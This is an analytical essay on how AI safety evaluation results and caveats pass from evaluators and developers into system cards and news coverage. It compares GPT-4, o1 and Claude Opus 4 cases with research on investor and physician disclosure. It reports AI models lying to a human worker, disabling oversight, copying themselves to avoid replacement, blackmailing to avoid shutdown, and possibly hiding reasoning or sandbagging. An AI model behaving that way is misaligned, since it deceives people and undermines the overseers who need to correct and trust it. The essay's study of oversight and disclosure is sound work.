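Companies sometimes announce a "pro forma" profit figure, which they have adjusted themselves, alongside the figure calculated under standard accounting rules. For example, a company that lost $10 million under those rules might report a pro forma profit of $5 million by leaving out $15 million in restructuring costs. Elliott (2006), in *Are investors influenced by pro forma emphasis and reconciliations in earnings announcements?*, found that nonprofessional investors were influenced by how much management emphasised the pro forma figure, but not by its mere presence. The effect seemed unintentional, since it did not come from a belief that the emphasised figure was more informative. *Pro Forma Disclosure and Investor Sophistication* (2006) discusses this experiment together with an earlier one, and reports that the relative placement of the two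 figures swayed only less sophisticated investors.

The influence on nonprofessionals shrank when the announcement included a reconciliation, which shows the steps from one figure to the other. But the reconciliation made analysts consider the adjusted figure more reliable, and they relied on it more. Whether the analysts were right to do so depends on whether the adjustments were sound.

This work is the best guide to placement, and it also suggests a remedy, which is to reconcile the developer's figure with the evaluator's. Suppose the accounting model's developer announces that the model concealed errors in 2% of runs. A reconciliation would show that the evaluator counted 24 deletions in 200 runs, and that the developer judged 20 of them to be the removal of duplicate entries, leaving 4. Readers could then dispute the exclusion of those 20. The comparison with profit reporting is imperfect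 because accounting rules define at least one of the two profit figures, while no such rules define a deception rate.

Warnings can also reduce the blame placed on whoever issued them. Auditors in the United States must now describe "critical audit matters", the parts of a company's accounts that required especially difficult or subjective judgement. Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues (2020), in *The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty*, tested these warnings on MBA students, financial analysts and attorneys. A warning lowered participants' confidence in the part of the accounts it concerned, and they held the auditor less responsible if a misstatement later came to light there. In a second study, with students standing in for jurors, warnings about uncertain measurements reduced blame, but warnings about how to classify something did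 not. Overall confidence in the financial statements did not change, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *New ‘Critical Audit Matters’ Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016), which describes the early experiments.

A caveat can inform readers and protect its author at the same time. Anthropic's admission that it had no results from Apollo's tests for the final Claude Opus 4 was useful to readers, but it might also have reduced the blame on Anthropic if the model had later caused harm. An evaluator that reports having too little time might get similar protection if it missed a fault. The audit experiments fit the evaluator's case better than the developer's, because the auditors were warning about the limits of their own work, while many of a developer's caveats concern someone else's finding.

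An outsider's warning can even make readers trust the company more. In an experiment by Kelton and Montague (2018), nonprofessional investors read accounts in which the auditor had added a paragraph highlighting an uncertain estimate. The paragraph made management seem more credible and made the investors more likely to invest. When management disclosed a range of possible values for the estimate, the effect changed only if the range was wide.

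Dennis, Griffin and Zehms (2019) point out in *The Value Relevance of Managers' and Auditors' Disclosures About Material Measurement Uncertainty* that people read auditors' information alongside management's. The Claude Opus 4 card likewise presented Apollo's advice and Anthropic's reply together. A company that prints advice against releasing its own model may seem unusually honest, and readers may then accept its explanation more easily, although its candour is much stronger evidence about the company than about whether a particular fix worked. Still, Apollo's advice was far blunter than a note about an uncertain estimate, so it may have had a different effect.

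Outside the laboratory, the audit warnings seem to have affected companies more than investors. Burke and colleagues (2023), in *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*, found that companies significantly changed the footnotes that auditors' warnings referred to, but the warnings on average gave the market no additional information. Investors may already have known about the problems. This gives some support to the idea that AI developers write more carefully about a topic when they expect an outsider to cover it too.

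### Whether readers discount an interested source

Readers could protect themselves from spin by trusting a company less when it has a stake in the result, but experiments have given mixed results on whether they do. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 internists abstracts about three invented drugs and varied the quality of the trials and the disclosed funding. The doctors trusted rigorous trials more, but they also trusted company-funded trials less, whatever the quality. According to an NEJM summary, they had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health.

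Two other experiments found no clear effect of disclosure. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, tested 75 real abstracts of company-funded trials on 354 French general practitioners. Confidence was 0.4 points out of 10 lower when the abstracts disclosed both the funding and the researchers' conflicts of interest, with an interval from −1.3 to 0.4. They designed the trial to detect only a large effect, so a moderate one remains possible. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, had 395 Dutch psychiatrists assess an invented trial. Average credibility was 4.64 out of 10 with company funding disclosed and 4.76 without it.

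One likely reason for the disagreement is that the American doctors knew their experiment was about funding disclosures, as *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012) notes, while the French and Dutch doctors did not know the purpose of theirs. When the Dutch psychiatrists were asked afterwards whether a drug company can influence a study's results, their agreement averaged 8.0 out of 10, yet the disclosure had not changed their assessment of the abstract. A line in a system card stating who paid the evaluator might have just as little effect on a reader who isn't already thinking about funding.

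Stronger disclosures can have much larger effects. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* describes an experiment in which 50 hospital clinicians read about an antidepressant study. Those who learned of ghostwriting and financial ties found the study less credible by about 1.4 standard deviations. The researchers disclosed several problems together, so the effect of ghostwriting alone is unknown. Ghostwriting is a problem of attribution, as it would be if a developer drafted an evaluator's conclusions. A system card differs because it carries the developer's name, so readers know from the start that the developer has an interest.

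Tijdink and colleagues also found that the psychiatrists rated a study as less credible when the new drug did better than an existing one (4.29) than when it did no better (5.10). If readers of system cards think the same way, they will believe an unfavourable finding more readily than a favourable one, even when the developer publishes both.

Independent assessment seems to raise credibility more reliably than disclosure lowers it, though the extra trust helps readers only if the assessment deserves it. Brundage and colleagues cite research from several industries in which auditing made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting did. They also cite polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation of AI to self-assessment by companies or direct testing by the government.

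Readers who automatically discount every developer's explanation equally will also be wrong about the developers whose fixes worked. Kesselheim and colleagues had a similar worry about medicine, that doctors would disregard good trials because of who had funded them. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) quotes their view that rigour should be "a primary determinant" of a trial's credibility.

### Caveats that inform and caveats that mislead

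A caveat is most useful when readers can tell from it how far to revise their estimate. Consider three sentences that a developer could truthfully put beside the 24 deletions in 200 runs:

- "The scenario was artificial." Customers will probably see fewer deletions, but the sentence doesn't indicate how many fewer, or whether the model would behave better in the same scenario now.
- "We have since retrained the model." Readers have a reason to expect improvement but must guess its size.
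- "We have since retrained the model, and the evaluator's repeat of the test found 6 deletions in 200 runs." Readers now have a figure of 3% for the same scenario.

The first two sentences can mislead readers into concluding that the problem has gone. Lay readers are probably most at risk, since spin and emphasis both swayed them more than they swayed experts. The third sentence gives readers a plain result to check the developer's interpretation against, as the abstracts in Shinohara and colleagues' experiment did.

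Researchers could test this with Claude Opus 4 by comparing readers' estimates with Apollo's retest, which found that, without the strong goal nudge, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot. Readers who did not know this result would see Apollo's original advice either alone or with Anthropic's caveats, then estimate how often the released model schemed compared with the snapshot. The caveats would have informed readers if those who saw them gave estimates closer to half than the others did, and misled them if they mostly answered "hardly ever".

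## How news reports pass on findings and caveats

Few people open a system card of more than 100 pages, so most who hear about an outside evaluator's finding hear about it from journalists, who have to shorten it. Caveats are easy to cut. Researchers have studied this closely in health news, where they can compare a scientific paper, the press release about it and the stories that followed.

### What health reporters take from press releases

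Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper by giving more direct advice, presenting correlations as causes, or applying animal results to people. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the work with 348 releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015.

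| Type of exaggeration | Exaggerated stories, 2011, if the release exaggerated | If it did not | Exaggerated stories, 2014–15, if the release exaggerated | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Correlation presented as a cause | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal results applied to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

Journalists therefore seem to deserve less blame than they usually get for exaggerated claims about causes and cures, because these were often already in the press release. The second study did not find the same pattern for advice, perhaps because the researchers had defined exaggerated advice too broadly. A reporter who told readers not to eat too much chocolate would have counted as exaggerating if the paper had not included that advice. The studies also can't prove that reporters copied the releases, since press officers and reporters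 may have misread some papers in the same way independently.

Caveats also tend to carry over from press releases to news stories, though reporters drop many of them. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), Sumner's team added 534 press releases from scientific journals to the university ones. When a release included a caveat about cause and effect, 46% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 10% when the release had none.

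*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether changing press releases would change the news. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 releases before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to get suggested edits to its headline and main claims, a suggested sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect, both, or neither. For a study linking wine to cancer, the added sentence might warn that the study was observational and could not show that wine was the cause. Press offices could reject the suggestions. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each release belonged to.

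The suggested edits to headlines and main claims had a small effect. News headlines matched the strength of the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested such edits and in 52% when they had not. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had suggested one and in 10% when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Many press offices had already started writing more carefully, so the groups differed less than the researchers had planned.

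A comparison of what the releases actually contained gave a much clearer result. About 20% of stories included a statement about cause and effect if the release had one, and under 1% did otherwise. This comparison is not randomised, so other differences between the releases might explain part of it. But the two results fit together. About 40% of releases in the groups with a suggested statement contained one, compared with 17% in the other groups. If a fifth of stories pass on a statement that reporters find in the release, that gap of 23 percentage points should produce a gap of about 5 points in the news:

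0.23 × 0.20 ≈ 0.05

The trial found a gap of 5 points. The evidence suggests that reporters can pass on only what the release includes, and that four out of five leave it out even when it is there.

Adding caveats didn't seem to reduce press releases' news coverage. In the randomised comparison, 53% of releases with a suggested statement made the news, compared with 56% of the others, not a significant difference. Exaggeration may sometimes increase coverage. Bratton and colleagues cite a study of 129 Dutch press releases in which exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, although the British studies found no such advantage.

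These results may not fully apply to AI. A university benefits from a stronger claim about its research, while a developer describing dangerous behaviour in its own model usually benefits from a weaker one. If reporters follow developers as closely as they follow universities, they may pass on unwarranted reassurance as readily as exaggeration. Health reporters also get a short release with the main points picked out, whereas a reporter covering a model launch may have a few hours to find them in a very long document.

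Recent studies of AI news have mostly examined which risks it covers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted articles from several countries by type of risk and found that the coverage of most types varied by country. It also compared American outlets by political leaning. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) likewise argues that news should inform risk assessment because it helps expose the harms of AI. These studies help show what the public hears about, but they reveal little about whether reports pass on caveats. An article on Claude Opus 4 would count towards the same topic whether or not it explained that a test was artificial. Studying caveats requires comparing the stories with the documents they describe.

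### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The system card OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 described tests by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. The team tested whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The card's main finding, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, was that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at all three in an early assessment.

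The card then gave an example. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked if it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

The evaluator later published a much fuller account because the example had "received more attention than we anticipated". According to the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, the model had substantial help. It was told to hire a person and given an account on the site. A researcher acted as its web browser, carrying out its commands and describing the results in text. When it reached the CAPTCHA, the model planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

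But nobody told the model to lie. It reasoned that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The help therefore weakens the example as evidence that GPT-4 could act on its own, but not as evidence that it would deceive someone. The plan also failed, because the CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model tried to submit the answer.

The system card included the model's reasoning about the excuse, but not the researcher's help or the expired CAPTCHA. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* warned in its second paragraph that some details were unclear because OpenAI had published only the broad outline. The article reported the "ineffective" finding in the ninth of its eleven paragraphs. It also explained that the evaluator had tested an earlier version that had not been trained for this kind of task, so a model with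 that training might do better, which makes the finding more worrying.

The Independent's *‘No, I’m not a robot’* named the evaluator in its third paragraph and listed several abilities the evaluator had assessed, but did not report that the model had proved ineffective. Futurism's *No, I’m not a robot* called the episode "a terrifying example of an algorithm being able to escape human control". The evaluator's main finding was close to the opposite, and a human had operated the browser throughout.

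Some outlets also misidentified who had run the test. Business Insider's *The latest version of ChatGPT told a TaskRabbit worker* (2023) attributed it to "OpenAI's" Alignment Research Center, and Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Impersonated a Blind Person to Fool a Taskrabbit* described the episode as part of OpenAI's own testing. Readers of these articles would not have known that an outside group was involved.

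OpenAI may not be responsible for the missing details. The Alignment Research Center wrote that "we reported some results" in the card, so it may have shortened the example itself. If the center had published its full account on launch day, reporters could have mentioned the hint and the expired puzzle.

### Apollo's tests of o1

OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024 with a system card that summarised Apollo's scheming tests. On the same day, Apollo published a separate paper that also covered other companies' models. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said at the time that Apollo was not claiming the scenarios were realistic.

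On his blog, Willison (2024) quoted some fairly low rates from the system card. When o1 believed that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. When it found memos about its replacement by a new model, it tried to copy itself over that model in 2% of cases.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s o1 model sure tries to deceive humans a lot* (2024) opened with the release and then reported that o1 tried to deceive people more often than GPT-4o and leading models from Meta, Anthropic and Google. That comparison can be accurate even if the behaviour is uncommon, but a reader who saw only "a lot" would probably have guessed a rate well above 5%. Axios' *AI's spooky "scheming" skill* (2024) had an equally eerie headline, but by its third paragraph it had explained that the testers gave the model a strong goal and evidence that its developer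 wanted something else. It also said that o1 "sometimes" tried to disable its oversight, which is a fairer summary than "a lot".

Rates can also mislead when a story gives only some of them. *OpenAI's o1 Lies to Developers to Save Itself From Being Shut Down*, from the business site DesignRush, described the model copying itself over its replacement without giving the 2% figure there. The next sentence reported that the model lied about its actions more than 80% of the time when questioned. If that 80% applied to the copying, the model would try to copy itself in 20 of 1,000 runs and lie about it in 16, but a reader who saw only the second rate might imagine 800 lies.

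### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail headlines

In May 2025, reporters covering Claude Opus 4 could choose between the result of Anthropic's own blackmail test and Apollo's advice against deploying an early snapshot of the model. These two striking findings were a few pages apart in Anthropic's system card. Apollo had not yet published its own account, so reporters had to rely on the card for both.

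Most outlets in this small sample led with blackmail. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* didn't mention Apollo. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened by calling the model capable of blackmail and not "afraid to use it", though the next sentence explained that the company in the test was fictional. Nolan's (2025) Fortune story, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, first mentioned Apollo's advice in the tenth paragraph. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) covered the blackmail first and then Apollo's finding.

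Wiggers (2025), in *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version*, made Apollo's advice the main story for TechCrunch and kept more of the caveats than the other reports did. In the sixth paragraph, Wiggers wrote that the version Apollo tested had a bug that Anthropic "claims to have fixed", that many of the tests used extreme scenarios, and that Apollo thought the deception would probably have failed.

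The table compares eight of these stories from the three cases. The sample is too small and too limited to well-known English-language outlets to show how common each pattern is.

| Outlet and model | Headline | First sentence | Where the main caveat appears | Who or what the story quotes | Was the evaluator's own account available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice, GPT-4 | "GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be 'Vision-Impaired' Human" | In a test, GPT-4 hired a worker by claiming a vision impairment | Paragraph 9 of 11: the model was "ineffective" at replicating itself | OpenAI's paper; the evaluator's head did not reply | No |
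| The Independent, GPT-4 | "ChatGPT successor tricks worker into thinking it is human" | The model persuaded a person to solve a puzzle for it | Nowhere | OpenAI's report; an Anthropic co-founder on AI progress | No |
| TechCrunch, o1 | "OpenAI's o1 model sure tries to deceive humans a lot" | OpenAI has released a smarter model | After the opening paragraph | OpenAI's paper | Yes |
| Axios, o1 | "AI's spooky 'scheming' skill" | Better reasoning seems to encourage models to deceive users | Paragraph 3: the testers' set-up | The pre-release review | Yes |
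| Axios, Opus 4 | "Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail" | The model is drawing attention for scheming as well as coding | Same sentence as Apollo's advice: "an early version" | Apollo, through the card; two Anthropic executives | No |
| BBC, Opus 4 | "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed" | Anthropic says its model sometimes attempts blackmail | Paragraph 13: the model had only two options | The card; an Anthropic researcher | Not applicable, since this was Anthropic's own test |
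| Nolan, Opus 4 | "Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down" | The model often resorts to blackmail when threatened with replacement | Paragraph 3: the model had only two options | Anthropic and Apollo, both through the card | No |
| Wiggers, Opus 4 | "A safety institute advised against releasing an early version" | An outside institute recommended against deploying an early version | Paragraph 6: the bug and the extreme scenarios | Apollo and Anthropic, both through the card | No |

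The reporters generally put the findings first and the caveats later, as news stories usually do. Headlines have the least room for caveats. Adams and colleagues note that a sub-editor, who may not have read the original document, normally writes the headline.

### Lost caveats and unchecked reassurance

Axios, Nolan and Wiggers all wrote that Apollo had tested an early version of Opus 4. This caveat was the easiest to keep because it was part of the name of the model tested. Axios also quoted Apollo on the worms, forged documents and hidden notes, but stopped just before the end of a long sentence, where Apollo said the deception would probably have failed.

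This suggests that news reports are more likely to keep a caveat when it is hard to separate from the finding. In the accounting example, "an early snapshot deleted error records in an artificial scenario" would probably reach readers more intact than a sentence about the deletions followed by "though the scenario was artificial". Three stories are very weak evidence for this rule, but a writer loses nothing by following it.

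Reporters also passed on the developer's reassurance. At Anthropic's developer conference, Axios asked executives about the behaviour and reported their insistence that the model was safe after the company's fixes. Axios was right to ask, but its story included no outside view of whether the fixes had worked. Wiggers was more careful, writing that Anthropic "claims to have fixed" the problem, which at least attributed the claim to the company. But calling the problem "a bug" made the explanation sound more complete than it was, because Anthropic had only partly explained Apollo's findings.

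Nolan avoided that mistake by linking the missing dataset only to the model's compliance with dangerous requests, where Anthropic's evidence was strongest. But this left Apollo's advice almost unexplained. Nolan's readers might therefore have worried too much about the released model, and Wiggers's too little.

Neither of them, nor Axios, reported Anthropic's admission that it had no results from these tests for the final model. This was the most important fact for judging the fix, and about ten words would have been enough to tell readers that Apollo had not retested the released version. Without that information, readers had no way to know that the question was still open, which made both errors more likely.

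The BBC's story shows how a paraphrase can be more reassuring than its source. Anthropic had written that its concerns did not amount to "a major new risk", while acknowledging that the model's greater abilities implied some potential increase in risk. The BBC paraphrased this as saying the behaviours "did not represent fresh risks", which left out the important word "major". It quoted the original words in the next paragraph, so attentive readers could correct the impression.

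Reporters did much better with the main caveat to the blackmail test. The BBC and Nolan explained that the model could only attempt blackmail or accept its replacement, and Fortune (2025) described the experiment as "highly engineered" when it returned to the subject a month later. Axios left out the forced choice and mentioned only that the model had started with less drastic efforts. This caveat is easier to report than the one about retraining because it is part of how the test worked. Readers can see from the setup why the result would not predict ordinary behaviour, without having to trust Anthropic about what happened afterwards.

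The reports were worse at passing on the numbers. Axios wrote that the model attempted blackmail "on multiple occasions", the BBC wrote "often", and Nolan wrote that it happened in most of the scenarios, but none of them gave the 84% figure. The BBC also quoted Anthropic's description of extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit" nine paragraphs before it explained the forced choice, so readers saw "rare" and "often" without the figure or the context that would have reconciled them.

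Reporters' choice of whom to quote gave Anthropic a further advantage. Axios quoted its chief executive and the head of its safety work, and the BBC quoted one of its researchers. Nobody from Apollo gave an interview for any of the four full stories on Opus 4, and no independent expert commented on Apollo's tests. Three of the stories quoted Apollo, but only from what Anthropic had printed in the system card.

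## What evaluators' own reports say beside the developers' accounts

Reporters covering Claude Opus 4 had only Anthropic's system card to work from. When an evaluator publishes its own report, readers can compare it with the developer's account. The best material for this comparison comes from METR, which has published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5 and a series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR usually agreed with the company that the risk was low, but they differed more over how well the evidence supported that conclusion. A one-line summary of METR's verdict would leave out that disagreement.

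### GPT-5 and the assurances METR relied on

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card focuses on two models, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, the successors to GPT-4o and o3. METR's conclusion also covered models that did not exist yet. METR later summarised it as saying that further incremental development of models like gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control. The wider scope is useful because a company may use a more capable model internally before releasing one.

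METR built on that conclusion when it assessed a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it considered a low-risk incremental improvement. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks about 162 minutes long, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. But its judgement assumed that OpenAI had made no risky changes to the model's architecture or training incentives. An evaluator can't learn that just by giving a model tasks, so it has to rely heavily on the developer.

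METR's conclusion about GPT-5 depended on OpenAI in a similar way. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review is good evidence only if the reasoning accurately reflects what the model was doing. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, the review might have found nothing even if the model was deceiving its testers.

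METR therefore relied partly on OpenAI's answers to its assurance checklist. It used a similar checklist with Anthropic later that year and printed the questions. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm, among other things, that:

- it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability;
- it had not penalised the model for writing about scheming or deception in its reasoning;
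- it had not seen the model deliberately do badly on tests at any point in training;
- METR had enough access to get performance comparable to the best the company had seen.

These questions are well chosen, because a false answer to any of them could make an honestly conducted test misleading. They also show how much even a signed outside report can depend on what the developer tells the evaluators.

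OpenAI also reviewed METR's GPT-5 text before publication, but according to Sato, the review didn't change METR's conclusions. METR opened its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and later its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, with a note that OpenAI had to approve the text. Readers of such a note know that OpenAI could have removed something, but not whether it did.

### The 2025 pilot report

In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial version of its risk reports, covering sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with an internal review and one by METR.

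METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its summary calls the risk "low" where Anthropic wrote "very low", but the review later uses "very low" too, so the difference probably means little. METR's detailed objections are more informative.

Anthropic based its case on the general claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while carrying out complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. METR agreed with the first claim and "mostly" agreed with the other two.

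METR's main objection was that hiding a bad aim might not be a complex task. A model could learn during training to habitually avoid writing about such an aim, which METR called "instinctual" reasoning. It might also learn to recognise tests without ever writing "this looks like a test". Anthropic's evidence about the model's goals came largely from tests, so METR thought the company had overstated how confidently it could rule out a hidden bad aim. METR still considered one unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

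METR's questions also led Anthropic to revise parts of its risk report. Anthropic had indicated in its checklist answers that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure matters a great deal for METR's main objection, since training that discourages a model from writing about bad aims could teach it to hide them. Anthropic later published information on the subject in its system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Readers of the finished risk report could see the corrected position, but they needed METR's account to learn how Anthropic had reached it.

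The same process made the two published documents look more alike. The review began on 20 August, and METR based its final text on a draft it received on 26 October. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic dealt with many of these before the final version, which listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. Such fixes are a good reason to have an outside review before publication, but someone who compared only the final texts would underestimate how much the two sides had disagreed. METR reported the earlier numbers in a footnote.

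Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on Anthropic's cuts to the risk report. The cuts covered technical details of Anthropic's data filtering and model training, the differences between its model generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, and considered the cuts reasonable. It recommended that Anthropic at least summarise the cuts about how the company had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. METR said this estimate and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only cuts that mattered to its assessment.

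METR admitted that it could not directly verify the compute estimate or publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. It also said that, to check for misrepresentation, it had wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but managed to interview only one before publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. The interview provides some evidence, but a developer that wanted to mislead METR could probably have passed this check.

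### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

In one section of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that section and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

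Here is an invented example of why these details matter. A company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether its model could do a junior colleague's job. Nineteen answer "no" and one doesn't answer. If the company counts the silence as a "no", it can announce that all 20 disagreed. If the silent researcher would have said "yes", the announcement is false. Even 20 real "no" answers would leave a lot of doubt, because if 14% of all the company's researchers believed the model could do the job, a sample of 20 would still miss every one of them about 5% of the time:

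0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

A larger sample would reduce that doubt, but it would not help if people misjudge what AI does for them. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. METR cited its earlier research on surveys like Anthropic's as another reason to doubt the answers.

METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could contribute to a catastrophe by substantially speeding up AI research before it could automate all of it. Evidence that a model can't replace a researcher would not rule this out.

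METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had run its own evaluations since the release of Opus 4.6 and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. A developer's summary that "METR agreed that the risk was very low" would be true but would omit METR's main criticism. This review is the clearest case in the series for letting evaluators publish their own reasons.

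METR published two reviews of the section, one of the report as it first received it and one taking account of changes Anthropic was expected to make. It recommended the original to readers. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Reviewing both versions is a good solution to the problem with the pilot report. A developer should correct its mistakes, but if readers see only a review of the corrected version, they can't judge how reliable the developer was before an outsider checked its work.

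For the sabotage report, METR (2026) also disclosed that it had read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers therefore knew roughly how much more METR had seen than they had.

### "Far from adequate" in October 2026

Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, covered more capable models. In the section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. METR responded on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

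Anthropic and the outside evaluators gave different weight to the same kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that undetected severe misalignment across most situations is "very unlikely". Other claims in the chain are about how far safeguards would limit the harm. Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

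This difference affects how long the reassurance should last. Good aims and strong safeguards might also keep a more capable successor safe if it has them too, but if the current model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its successor may not be safe. Someone who knew only that both sides called the risk low could easily miss this.

Anthropic's report has a section acknowledging that its models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believed, that they might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their behaviour could change suddenly as they grew. Anthropic disclosed these important weak points in its argument, so concealment can't explain its difference with METR, which thought they should reduce readers' confidence more.

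In the public version, Anthropic withheld some examples that bore on how well it monitored its models. METR, which had read the internal version, told readers that these examples had made it think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could not describe the examples, but its warning was far more useful than a note that Anthropic had cut something, because it told readers which way to revise their opinion.

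Readers could also confuse cuts to Anthropic's report with cuts to METR's review. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review. Jurkovic and colleagues stated that Anthropic redacted nothing from it, and that they changed none of their conclusions, only minor wording and some points of clarity and method. But someone who read that "no redactions were made" might wrongly assume that the public had seen all the evidence METR relied on.

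METR also disclosed that this was a fairly light review, based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. The review therefore tests Anthropic's argument more than the facts it relies on. A reviewer who can read only the argument may find it inadequate when the company has better evidence elsewhere, or may accept a claim that the company's records would contradict.

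A short summary can preserve both parts of METR's verdict. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading omits METR's reason for thinking the risk was low, but it would not lead anyone to mistake METR's agreement about the risk for an endorsement of the report.

### Just under two or roughly two

METR had much deeper access for its review of another section of the August report, the one on automated research. It read a private version of the report and saw extensive internal data. On 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

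One difference is mostly in wording. The consultant Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, an article about the assessment, that Anthropic said in its public report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

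Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, and the company had a reason to think the real figure was lower. But "not yet" implies that Anthropic knew the figure was below 2, when its private report shows that it was unsure. "Probably a little under 2, but possibly more" would have been just as short and would have revealed no secrets about how Anthropic trains its models.

METR was uncertain too. Most of its staff on the project thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. METR's main statistical analysis gave a figure of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. These ranges are too wide for the gap between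 1.97 and 2 to mean much. They don't show that Anthropic's August estimate was wrong, because they describe a later date and include causes other than AI.

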